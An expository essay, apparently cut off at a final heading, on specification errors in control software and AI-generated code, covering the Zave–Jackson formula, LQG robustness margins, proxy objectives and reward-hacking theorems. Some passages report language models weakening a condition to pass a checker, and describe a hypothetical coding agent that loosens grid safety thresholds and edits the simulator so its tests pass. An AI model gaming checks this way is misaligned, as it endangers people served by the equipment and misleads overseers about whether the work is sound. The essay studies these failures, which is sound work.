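# Specification errors in AI-generated control software: correct code aimed at the wrong target

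## How a program can be correct and still do the wrong thing

Control software runs physical equipment such as waterworks valves, car brakes, aircraft control surfaces and rovers. Engineers usually build a control program from a specification, a written statement of what the program must do, and then check the program against it. Sometimes the program passes this check and the equipment still does harm because the specification was wrong or incomplete. This is a specification error. Researchers have studied such errors for decades, mostly within requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that covers working out what a system is for and writing it down. AI language models can now write both the control programs and the specifications, which creates some new ways for these errors to occur.

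A constructed example shows how the error works. A water tank is 2.00 m deep. An electric valve lets water in, and a float on an arm measures the level. The owners want the tank well filled and never want it to overflow. An engineer writes two lines of specification:

- While the level reading is below 1.80 m, keep the valve open.
- While the level reading is 1.80 m or more, keep the valve shut.

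A programmer implements both lines exactly. One day the float jams at 1.50 m. The reading stays there, so the valve stays open, as the first line requires. The water rises a centimetre a second and spills over the rim 50 seconds later. A tester who checks the log will find no moment when the program broke either line.

Control engineers call the physical equipment or process that a controller acts on the plant, which here is the tank and its pipework. The float is a sensor, which turns something in the plant into a number, and the valve is an actuator, which turns a command into a physical change. A program like this would typically run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads the sensors, runs the program and sets the outputs in a cycle called the scan, which repeats many times a second. The program's commands to the valve change the level, which changes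 the next reading. This return path is called feedback, and the controller and plant together form a closed loop. The jammed float broke the loop because the program could still change the water level, but the level no longer affected the readings.

The requirement in this story is that the tank does not overflow, and it would be the same if nobody had ever built a controller. The specification has to be about readings and valve commands, because the program has no access to the water, only to a number that arrives at an input. If the programmer had typed 2.80 for 1.80, the program would differ from the specification. That would be an implementation error, an ordinary bug. Here the program follows its specification correctly, but that specification differs from the requirement.

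Each gap needs its own check. Verification compares the program with its specification, while validation checks whether the specification, and eventually the finished system, meets the requirement. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased the two as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The tank program is easy to verify. A tester can feed it all 201 readings from 0 to 2.00 m in centimetre steps and check the valve command for each. It passes on all of them, including 1.50 m, but no test of this kind can tell a true reading of 1.50 m from a jammed one. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, explains why validation is harder to automate than verification. Whether a program satisfies a precise specification is not a matter of opinion, but competent people can disagree about what is true of the world, and so about whether the specification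 fits it.

### The Zave–Jackson formula

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how the pieces fit together in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave recalls that the two of them felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic matters better, among them what control is and what requirements mean. The course slides of Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, give the result as one line, which they call the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

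$$D, S \vdash R$$

In $D, S \vdash R$, $R$ is the requirement, $S$ is the specification, and $D$ is domain knowledge, which is everything people know or assume about the machine's surroundings. The assumed part of $D$ is also called environment assumptions. The symbol $\vdash$ means that the right side follows logically from the left. Godfrey and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light, where $S$ is that crossing directions never show green together and $R$ is that crossing traffic does not collide. $R$ does not follow from $S$ without the assumptions that drivers obey the lights and that their cars work.

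For the tank, $D$ needs three assumptions:

1. The reading is within 5 cm of the true level.
2. With the valve open, the water rises at most 1 cm a second.
3. The valve closes fully within 2 seconds of the command, and a closed valve lets nothing in.

Suppose the true level reaches 1.85 m. The reading is then at least 1.80 m by assumption 1, so the program orders the valve shut at its next scan. The valve finishes closing within 2 seconds by assumption 3, and the water rises at most 2 cm in that time by assumption 2. The level therefore never gets much past 1.87 m, which is 13 cm below the rim. This reasoning was still correct on the day of the flood, but assumption 1 was false.

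In *From Worlds to Machines*, the requirements engineer van Lamsweerde adds that the statements on the left must be consistent with one another, a condition that is easy to overlook. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a specification whose assumptions cannot all be true will "prove" any requirement.

### Where it goes wrong

According to Godfrey and colleagues, if nobody can prove the formula, at least one of three things is wrong: the requirements are incorrect or unreasonable, the system does not do enough, or the engineers have not assumed enough about the environment. These cases are fortunate because the failed proof is a warning. The errors that reach real equipment tend to be ones where the proof succeeds, or would succeed if anyone wrote it out, but is about the wrong thing.

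Godfrey and colleagues also describe a coin-operated turnstile in a city park, with two requirements: nobody enters without paying, and anyone who has paid may enter. Without the second requirement, a turnstile welded shut would be correct, because it satisfies the first. Their own specification has the opposite flaw. It requires the barrier to be unlocked if the number of coins inserted is greater than the number of turns of the barrier. Read strictly, this does not cover the case in which nobody has paid, so a turnstile that never locks also satisfies it. Most human readers supply the "only if" without noticing, but a proof checker working from a literal translation will not.

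**The specification can rest on a false assumption about the environment.** The jammed float is one example, and van Lamsweerde gives a less obvious one. A car is supposed to release its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to leave. No sensor detects that intention, so the designers assume that the driver wants to start if and only if the accelerator is down, and that the accelerator is down if and only if the engine speed is rising. The specification then needs only one rule, which is to release the brake when the engine speed rises. But on a hot day the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, and the brake releases when nobody intends to drive. The controller has met its specification, but the second assumption was false because of a part of the car that handbrake designers would not think to check. The 1993 accident in which an Airbus overran a wet runway at Warsaw may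 have involved a similar assumption linking turning wheels to the aircraft being on the ground.

Guarding against one false assumption usually introduces another. The tank's engineer could add a third line that shuts the valve and sounds an alarm if the reading has not changed for ten seconds while the valve is open. If the float jammed, the water would then stop at about 1.97 m in the worst case, just below the rim. But the new line assumes that a working float never stays still for ten seconds during filling, and it will stay still whenever people draw water as fast as the valve lets it in. The controller would then cut off the supply when demand is highest. Godfrey and colleagues advise weighing, for each assumption, how likely it is to fail against how much harm the failure would do. Where power cuts are common, for instance, a traffic light may warrant a backup battery that lets it flash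 red in all directions.

**A proxy objective.** Some controllers do not follow rules like the tank's. An optimiser chooses their actions, or chooses the controller itself, so as to make some quantity as small or as large as it can. That quantity is the objective; control engineers call it a cost function and machine-learning researchers a reward function. For the tank it might be

$$J = \sum_t (h_t - 1.80)^2 + \lambda \sum_t |u_t - u_{t-1}|$$

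where $h_t$ is the level in metres at scan $t$, $u_t$ is 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is shut, and $\lambda$ is the price of moving the valve. The first sum penalises distance from 1.80 m and the second penalises wear. With $\lambda$ at zero, wear costs nothing, and the optimiser will work the valve to destruction if that holds the level a millimetre closer. With $\lambda$ large enough, the cheapest course over any fixed period is never to touch the valve, whatever the water does. The owners want something in between, and they have probably never thought about it as a number.

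Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Their example is a robot that should move a mug quickly without breaking it or anything else. The written objective might reward keeping some distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position, but leave out how hard the robot grips the mug. A proxy objective differs from a faulty rule because an optimiser searches for low values of $J$, so if unwanted behaviour gives a low value, the search tends to find it.

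Suppose a tank is a cylinder lying on its side, and the owners ask for filling to stop at 90 per cent, meaning 90 per cent of the volume. The engineer takes it as 90 per cent of the height, which in such a tank is nearly 95 per cent of the volume. The programmer and the tester both work properly from the engineer's document, so the program follows the document correctly but overfills the tank. Specialists make this mistake too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a benchmark for AI-written programs that come with machine-checked proofs, and found 80 flawed specifications among its reference answers. In 21 of them, the fault was a misinterpretation of the prose description.

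These kinds overlap. The 90 per cent case could also be classed as a false assumption about the shape of the tank, and the choice of label matters little.

### What counts as a specification error

A failure counts as a specification error only if the program met its written specification. Without this rule, people could blame the specification for any bad program, and nobody could tell whether better checking of the code would have helped.

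The distinction between implementation and specification errors takes some care to apply when a document passes through several hands. Suppose the owners' note reads "shut at 1.80 m", and a language model writing code directly from the note converts the figure wrongly. This is an implementation error, because the program does not do what the note states. Now suppose the model first turns the note into a formal specification, a statement in logic that a machine can check, and makes the same mistake there. The code then satisfies the formal specification, but the mistake is a specification error, because the program was built and checked against that specification. Both mistakes cause the same flood, but verification would have caught only the first.

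The second sort may matter more. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, accepts that some software failures happen because a program doesn't satisfy its formal specification, but argues that most failures probably have other causes.

Easterbrook notes that many authors, and the 1998 IEEE standard on software requirements, treat requirements and specification as the same thing. In *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues report that specialists who met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in September 2025 did not agree on what a specification is; some counted nearly any software artefact as one. So when an accident report or a fault database attributes a failure to "the requirements", the phrase may refer to either gap, and the reader has to compare what the program did with what the document asked for to tell which.

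### Where an AI model comes in

A language model can now do nearly every step in this chain. It can write code from a prose request, and the request is then the specification. In the looser style known as vibe coding, the specification is the whole history of prompts and feedback up to the point where the user is satisfied. The model can also turn prose into a formal specification, or write the objective for an optimiser, the tests, or the environment assumptions.

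A model might read the 90 per cent instruction as height instead of volume. If it writes only the code, a tester who has seen the drawings and thinks in volumes will get an unexpected result and ask about it. If it also writes the tests, they check that the valve shuts at 90 per cent of the height, and they pass. A formal specification based on the same reading states the same limit in logic, and the proof succeeds. An objective based on that reading penalises distance from the same wrong level. The code, tests, specification and objective all agree, and a reviewer sees a program with passing tests and a proof.

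Suppose, using invented numbers, that whoever writes the code misreads one instruction in ten, whoever writes the tests does so independently at the same rate, and only one wrong reading is possible. Both misread an instruction one time in a hundred, and the tests pass anyway. In another 18 cases in a hundred, exactly one of them misreads it, so the tests fail and somebody investigates. If a single author derives code and tests from a single reading, the code is still wrong ten times in a hundred, but the tests pass in all ten. Real people are not fully independent, since a badly worded sentence can mislead two readers in the same way, but two people with different backgrounds are still likely to differ more than two outputs of one model given one prompt.

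The Dagstuhl participants raised this worry about a model that writes both code and specification, and wanted a mix of models so that one could check another. Faulty code can also distort the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found models fitting the specification to a faulty program instead of to the requirement, and *LiveFMBench* (2026) reports that a model weakened a condition, apparently to get it past the checker. Chechik and colleagues also summarise preliminary work by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, who had people and AI agents each design search-and-rescue drones. The agents' documents were well formed, but errors of meaning cascaded through them, and Castillo-Effen called the results "specifictions".

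A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both assume the float's reading is the water level, they will agree, and neither specification will account for a jammed float. The Dagstuhl group on domain modelling called it a bad idea for non-experts to write the environment assumptions with a model's help, because they cannot judge its output. But the group favoured giving the same tool to people who know the equipment, partly because a model can list edge cases and failure scenarios that an expert has overlooked.

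## Mathematical results on optimising the wrong objective

In control theory, a controller is optimal if no other controller gives a lower value of a stated cost. Someone has to choose that cost, so an optimal controller can still be useless. By the late 1970s control theorists had found several ways this can happen. Their examples are small enough to check by hand, and they make the newer theorems on proxy objectives in AI easier to judge.

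### What "optimal" guarantees

The textbook case is the linear-quadratic (LQ) problem. The engineer describes the plant by its state $x$, a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and temperatures. In a linear plant the state changes at the rate

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu$$

where $u$ is the controller's command and $A$ and $B$ are matrices of constants. The cost is

$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt$$

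The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for distance from the target, $x = 0$, and $R$ sets the penalty for control effort. The control law with the lowest total penalty always has the form $u = -Kx$, and a computer can find the constants in $K$ almost instantly. The designer only has to choose $Q$ and $R$.

Suppose the water tank is now modelled as if its pipework could fill or drain it at any rate. Let $x$ be the deviation of the level from 1.80 m, and let the controller set the rate $u$ at which the level changes, so that $\dot x = u$. If the cost is $\int (q x^2 + u^2)\,dt$, the best law is $u = -Kx$ with $K = \sqrt{q}$. With $q$ at 0.0001, $K$ is 0.01 per second and the controller takes nearly four minutes to close 90 per cent of a gap. With $q$ at 10,000, $K$ is 100 per second, and for a gap of 10 cm the controller demands that the level change at 10 metres a second, a thousand times faster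 than the real inlet can manage. Each controller is optimal for its own $q$, so an engineer could pick any positive $K$ at random, set $q$ to $K^2$, and truthfully call the result optimal.

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, worked out how far this goes. The usual problem starts from a cost and looks for the controller. Kalman started from the controller and looked for the costs that would make it optimal, assuming a linear plant with constant coefficients, one command, and a measurement of every state. His answer uses the return difference. Cut the loop at the actuator, feed in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, and compare it with the wave that comes back around the loop. If the returning wave is $-L(i\omega)$ times the one that went in, the return difference is $1 + L(i\omega)$. A stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when

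$$|1 + L(i\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency.}$$

For the tank, $L$ is $K/i\omega$, and the inequality holds for every positive $K$.

So we can infer almost nothing from optimality about whether the tank controller is fast, slow or buildable, but we can infer something about its robustness. Suppose the actuator delivers $m$ times what the controller commands. The loop reaches the edge of instability when $mL = -1$, or $L = -1/m$. Kalman's inequality rules out every real value of $L$ between −2 and 0, so no $m$ above one half can bring the loop to that edge. An LQ controller that measures every state therefore tolerates an actuator at little more than half strength, or at ten times its strength. It also tolerates up to 60 degrees of extra phase lag (a delay in the timing of the wave).

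These margins are generous, but they apply only to the model. The tank's valve takes up to 2 seconds to act. If this is a pure delay, the loop is stable only while $K$ times the delay stays below $\pi/2$, which puts $K$ below about 0.79. A designer who sets $q = 1$, the value most people would try first, gets $K = 1$. At that $K$, a 2-second delay adds about 115 degrees of phase lag, which exceeds the 90-degree phase margin, so the water level swings further each time.

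Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971), in *Good, bad, or optimal?*, criticised proposals to regulate industrial plants this way. They argued that such control is usually not feasible and, where it is, can have serious defects. The tank example shows how either problem could arise, since the pipework cannot achieve $K = 100$, and $K = 1$ is achievable but causes oscillation. The problem statement can account for some of this. Deley and Franklin (1965), in *Optimal Bounded Control of Linear Sampled-Data Systems With Quadratic Loss*, limited the command. The optimal law then has different coefficients in different regions of the state space, and they proposed storing these in a computer. This makes the description of the plant more accurate but leaves the weights as the designer set them.

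### Doyle's counterexample

Few real controllers measure every state. They usually estimate the missing ones with a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects it from the measurements. If the disturbances are random with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the best controller applies the LQ gains to the filter's estimates and is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. In the late 1970s theorists knew the margins for the LQ case but not how much of them survived the addition of the filter. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) used a two-state example to show that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

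The plant is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $C$ means that the sensor reads only the first state. Left alone, this plant is unstable and its state grows exponentially. A random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$ pushes both states equally, and noise of intensity 1 corrupts the measurement. The cost is the expected value of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by $-f$, and the filter corrects both estimates with the gain $d$, where

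$$f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Now let the actuator deliver $m$ times the command while the filter goes on assuming that $m$ is 1. Four numbers describe the closed loop, two true states and two estimates, and its behaviour depends on the roots of a polynomial of degree four, the characteristic polynomial. The loop is stable only if every root has a negative real part, which requires every coefficient to be positive. Only the last two depend on $m$:

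$$\text{linear term: } d+f-4+2(m-1)df, \qquad \text{constant term: } 1+(1-m)df.$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$, $f$ and $d$ are both 10, so $df = 100$ and the constant term is $1 + 100(1-m)$. This term falls to zero at $m = 1.01$, so the loop is on the edge of stability when the actuator is 1 per cent stronger than its nominal strength. At 2 per cent, the state grows without bound. As $m$ decreases below 1, the linear term reaches zero at $m = 0.92$, but the full stability test fails slightly earlier, at about 0.93. The loop is therefore stable only when the actuator is between about 93 and 101 per cent of its nominal strength.

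Larger weights narrow this window. With $q$ and $\sigma$ at 10,000, the upper margin is about one part in ten thousand. As both weights approach zero, $f$ and $d$ approach 4, so no choice of weights in this example lets the loop tolerate an actuator more than 6.25 per cent too strong. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often raised these weights as a rule of thumb for making a loop less sensitive, but in this example raising them made the loop more sensitive.

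The arithmetic is correct. The cost is an average over disturbances to a plant in which $m$ is exactly 1, so it does not account for behaviour at 1.02. The plant's owner surely wanted a loop that stays stable when the actuator is slightly too strong, but the cost does not include that requirement. The same problem arises whether an engineer or a language model picks $q$ and $\sigma$, and some researchers now let models write objectives.

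The example is unusual because the same disturbance enters both states at once. If it enters only at the actuator, a designer can recover most of the lost margin, though the default weights still give a poor result. With $q$ and $\sigma$ both at 1, the loop stays stable for gains between about 91 and 108 per cent of nominal. With $\sigma$ at a million, it stays stable from about half to six times the nominal gain. Doyle had already suggested this sort of remedy, adding fictitious noise to the filter's design. The resulting controller is robust, but it is designed for disturbances the plant does not have and is no longer optimal for the real ones. The designer also has to know that robustness was missing before applying the remedy. Doyle advised LQG designers to test the margins of each design separately.

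### A better score and an unstable loop

Doyle's loop is at least stable when the model is exact. Some newer methods work without a model, adjusting a controller's parameters directly until a performance score stops improving. Control researchers call this direct policy optimisation. It is closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems* (Sznaier and Bozdag, 2025) uses a one-state plant to show that such a search can reach the best possible score and lose stability in the process.

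At each time step their plant multiplies its output by 1.1 and adds the command, so any deviation grows by 10 per cent a step unless the controller opposes it. The task is to follow a pulse: the target jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back. The score is the square root of the summed squared errors, and lower is better. Sznaier and Bozdag first calculated the best score for linear controllers that keep the loop internally stable, meaning that a bounded signal entering anywhere in the loop produces only bounded signals everywhere. That score is $1.1\sqrt2$, or about 1.56. Then they ran a standard numerical search on the score alone. It returned a controller with a score of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, which is 9 per cent better. In ordinary notation, with $e_k$ for the error at step $k$, it is

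$$u_k = u_{k-1} + e_k - 1.1\,e_{k-1}.$$

This controller follows the pulse perfectly except for one step at each jump. But if the error grows by exactly 10 per cent a step, $e_k$ equals $1.1\,e_{k-1}$, so the last two terms cancel and the command does not change. A runaway plant produces exactly this kind of error. If the command is nudged once by a thousandth while the target is zero, the controller removes nine tenths of the effect at the next step. From then on its command is zero while the remaining ten-thousandth grows. About a hundred steps after the nudge, the error is larger than the original pulse. Engineers call this an unstable pole-zero cancellation, because a factor in the controller exactly cancels the plant's instability in the path between target and error.

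The pulse test contains no nudges, so the fault does not affect the score. Monitoring the commands does not reveal it either, because they stay small. The best score an internally stable linear controller can achieve is 1.56, so a linear controller with a lower score is internally unstable. The improved score is therefore evidence of the fault, but calculating the 1.56 limit requires a model of the plant, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

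The result doesn't require a linear controller. Sznaier and Bozdag proved that any continuous controller with finite memory that scores $\sqrt2$ for pulses of every height must have an unbounded response to some bounded disturbance. They also trained a small neural network to reach that score, and its output became unbounded when they added noise to the command.

Adding a penalty for control effort to the score does not help either, because the search returns a different controller with the same cancellation. Adding noise during training can help, depending on where it is added. Noise on the command gave a stable controller with 25 per cent worse performance, whereas noise on the target signal left the fault in place. For another plant, a controller trained with noise on the command became unstable when the target signal fluctuated. Another remedy is to find any stabilising controller first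 and then optimise a second one on top of it. In the example this gave nearly the best stable performance. The guarantee covers only minimum-phase plants, whose inverse is also stable, and the method does not supply the first controller.

The example is tiny, and an engineer who simulated the loop with any disturbance would see the fault within seconds. It is useful because the mechanism is completely visible, as it would not be in a network with a million weights.

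### Objectives that leave something out

In both control examples the objective omits something people need, and the omission costs them. Is that a general rule? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave conditions under which it is. In their model a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and a machine optimises a proxy that mentions fewer than $L$ of them. They assume the following:

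1. More of any attribute is always better for the person, and more of any mentioned attribute always raises the proxy.
2. The attributes compete. A physical limit on the whole set means that, once it binds, the machine can raise one only by lowering another.
3. The machine can move to any state within the limit, and it continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.
4. Nobody changes the proxy.

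A further, more technical condition is that, for any level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a long enough move in any direction ends somewhere impossible or bad, typically because of diminishing returns. Under these conditions, for any level of value, however low, optimising the proxy ends below that level if the lowest possible setting of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy mentions.

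The proof starts with the possible state that has the highest proxy value among those still acceptable to the person. The technical condition guarantees that this state exists. Lowering the unmentioned attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one gives another possible state with a strictly higher proxy value. That state cannot be acceptable, because the first had the highest proxy value of any acceptable state. A machine that maximises the proxy must therefore leave the acceptable set.

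For example, suppose a machine has 10 kW to share between two attributes, the power of its drive and the power of its cooling fans. It produces nothing without drive and soon seizes without cooling, so let its value to the owner be the product of the two powers. The objective rewards only drive power.

| Stage | Drive (kW) | Cooling (kW) | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
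| Spare power all used | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Optimiser starts on the cooling | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Later | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The proxy improves in every row. The owner's value first quadruples, which might persuade everyone that the objective is fine, and then collapses. How far it falls depends on the floor. If the wiring never allows the fans less than 1 kW, the machine ends at 9, which is still better than where it started. The end is worse than the start only if the fans can drop below about 0.42 kW. (Measured on a logarithmic scale, where value has no lower limit, the example meets all the conditions of the theorem.)

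The theorem does not predict how an ordinary control loop will behave. Many control objectives have a natural end point. Once the water is at 1.80 m and staying there, a tracking objective gives no reason to take anything more from elsewhere. Objectives such as output per hour have no end point and are much closer to the case the theorem describes. A controller with one valve also cannot trade attributes in every combination, as the machine in the model can, so it may be unable to make the worst trades. Interlocks and fuses limit how far other attributes can fall, and plant engineers retune controllers. I would read the theorem as a reason to distrust early gains, because the second row of the table looks like success and the proxy gives no signal when the gains start to reverse.

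### Hackable proxies and Goodhart's law

In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their main result is that, if the designer allows every possible policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if it is constant and so ranks no policy above another.

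The argument relies on a policy's total reward being a linear function of how often the policy visits each situation. Suppose a machine has two running modes. The true reward is 1 per minute in mode A and 2 per minute in mode B, and the proxy swaps these values. Moving one minute from B to A raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. Any two rewards that rank policies differently have some such shift between them, and if every policy is available, some change of policy produces it. The result no longer applies when there are only a few fixed policies to choose from. A proxy might then score two settings equally although one is better, and still never favour a worse setting over a better one. Much of industrial control fits this case because engineers often pick among a few tested settings, but a search over the weights of a neural network does not.

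*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) places this result alongside several others, among them a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent judged on a limited set of measurements must under-invest in whatever the measurements omit. All of them are relatives of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four variants, and equipment offers an example of each:

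- Regressional: an engineer tries fifty tunings once each and keeps the top scorer, which was probably also lucky.
- Extremal: pump speed is a good stand-in for flow until the pump runs so fast that vapour bubbles form and the flow stops rising.
- Causal: a thermometer tracks the room's temperature, but heating the thermometer does not warm the room.
- Adversarial: operators whose bonus depends on a low alarm count switch alarms off.

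The pump example is the one to worry about with optimised controllers, because engineers check a proxy in the range where the plant normally runs, and a strong optimiser may move the plant out of that range.

### How much would the designer have to write down?

If omissions are the problem, the designer could write a longer objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to calculate how much longer. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. The agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever policy scores best on the proxy. Performance counts as catastrophic below a threshold $V^\dagger$. This lies between the result of a policy chosen in ignorance, which they take to be useless but harmless, and the much worse result of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. To stay above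 the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a capable agent can bring about the outcome it aims at, maximised over all outcomes. The small number $\varepsilon$ reflects how well an agent does when it optimises an arbitrary goal. The KL term measures the difference between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $\varepsilon$. It grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Any particular safe outcome may be unreachable, so the designer also needs roughly $1/p$ fallbacks.

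With invented values of 0.5 for the threshold, 0.01 for $\varepsilon$ and one in a million for $p$, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than most phone photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for a software agent. They suggest a single outcome, meaning a whole history of prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to describe, with perhaps millions or billions of fallbacks. These are rough guesses, and whether the bound is worrying depends on them.

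Marklund and colleagues give an example involving control software. An electricity company assigns a highly capable coding agent to maintain the code that manages its grid. The objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues agree that any such failure can typically be patched once someone has identified it, but they doubt that anyone can list all of them in advance.

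The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the worth of each outcome is independent of the worth of every other. For a tank, this would mean that learning that a 5 cm overflow is bad tells you nothing about a 6 cm overflow, but physical requirements are not independent in this way. Marklund and colleagues offer a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal worth, and $p$ then refers to reaching a group. Three groups might be enough for the tank: too full, too empty and fine. A competent controller can reach any of them almost surely, so $p$ is near 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would not help with the coding agent, because similar outcomes are often reachable or unreachable together. That may be right for an agent with broad access to a company's software, but it is a weak argument for a program whose only output is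 a valve position.

The premise that ignorant behaviour is harmless fits some machines better than others. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over, but an unstable aircraft with an untrained network crashes. For plants like Doyle's, incompetent control is also dangerous, so the contrast between safe ignorance and dangerous skill mostly disappears.

Later in the year Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, changed the yardstick in a way that suits control better. They object that theorists usually measure performance as a shortfall from the best possible, which cannot separate a slightly wasteful controller from a destructive one. They start from the baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$, which is what happens if nobody deploys the new agent. The other reference point is the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, the value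 of a course of events with no relation to what people want. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In a toy grid world, the calculated baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scores 7 has done harm, but only to a degree of about 0.1, and one that scores 3.9 has lost half of the baseline value. For a factory, the baseline is the old controller's performance, which plant owners can measure.

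### Optimising less, or within limits

Real optimisers run for a limited time and within limits, so they may avoid some of the failures in these theorems. In model predictive control, a common industrial method, the controller plans a short way ahead, subject to hard limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure, and replans at each step. A limit on the fans in the 10 kW machine would have prevented the collapse, but the engineer would have had to think of the fans to write it, and could then have included them in the objective too. Stability proofs for these controllers also mostly assume that every state is measured perfectly. Doyle's example shows that such a proof gives little assurance once a filter supplies the missing states.

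Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In the first, the machine must leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the 10 kW example, cooling then stays at 2 kW, drive rises to 8 kW, and the owner is left with a value of 16. They concede that it is hard to keep a machine from changing a large set of unlisted attributes.

In the second, a person checks at regular intervals and rewrites the objective to reward whatever matters most at the time. At 8 kW of drive and 2 kW of cooling, another kilowatt of cooling is worth four times as much as another kilowatt of drive, so the person rewards cooling. The value rises until both reach 5 kW, where it is 25 and the person stops. This result is guaranteed only if the machine wastes nothing and shifts power slowly relative to the time between checks. If it might be wasteful, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off immediately.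 A person can adjust a factory's production targets this way every week, but can't supervise a control loop that runs a thousand times a second.

In the March paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. They penalise the agent for departing from the best policies it could have chosen in ignorance, and vary the penalty to control how strongly it optimises the proxy. However little information the proxy may carry, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength improves on those starting policies, provided they are not all equally good. The theorem doesn't identify that combination or guarantee an improvement with the proxy an engineer already has.

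A bound that an engineer could in principle calculate comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They start from a reference policy, for which an existing controller could serve, and a proxy whose correlation $r$ with the true reward is known on the states and actions the reference policy visits. Let $p$ now stand for the new policy's average proxy score, in standard deviations above the reference. Let $\chi^2$ measure how differently the new policy spreads its time over states and actions. The gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is then at least

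$$r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

Suppose the correlation $r$ is 0.8 and the new policy scores 1. If it stays fairly close to the old policy, with $\chi^2$ at 2, the true gain is at least 0.2. If it reaches the same score by behaving very differently, with $\chi^2$ at 5, the lower bound falls to −0.4 and no longer guarantees any gain. Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this lower bound, assuming that the true reward is the worst one consistent with the correlation.

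The bound holds only if the new policy never enters a state, or takes an action, that the old one did not. In states or actions the old policy never covered, the true reward could be anything. If the old controller's log never shows the tank above 1.85 m, a high correlation in that log is not evidence about the true reward at 1.99 m. The method therefore suits changes to a plant that has run for years and has a long log that includes abnormal operation. A new plant has no log, so its engineers would have to get the reference policy and the correlation from a simulator, which depends on its own assumptions about the environment.

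## What a proof of correctness leaves unproved

A log or a simulator covers only the situations it happens to contain, but a proof can cover all of them. In formal verification an engineer writes the specification in logic, and a tool called a verifier tries to prove that the specification allows every behaviour of the program. The specification usually has two parts. The precondition $P$ picks out the inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition $Q$ picks out the acceptable outputs for each input. If $C(x)$ is the program's output on input $x$, the verifier has to establish that

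$$P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, C(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

A tester can try all 201 readings of the tank's one sensor, but a program that reads four such sensors has 1.6 billion combinations of readings to test, and one that remembers past readings has far more cases. For a controller that runs indefinitely, the specification covers whole sequences of readings and commands, and assumptions about the plant take the place of the precondition.

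In the terms of the Zave–Jackson formula, the verifier shows that the program satisfies $S$. Showing that $D$ and $S$ together imply $R$ requires a separate proof, and no proof can show that $D$ is true of the actual plant.

### Sound and complete specifications

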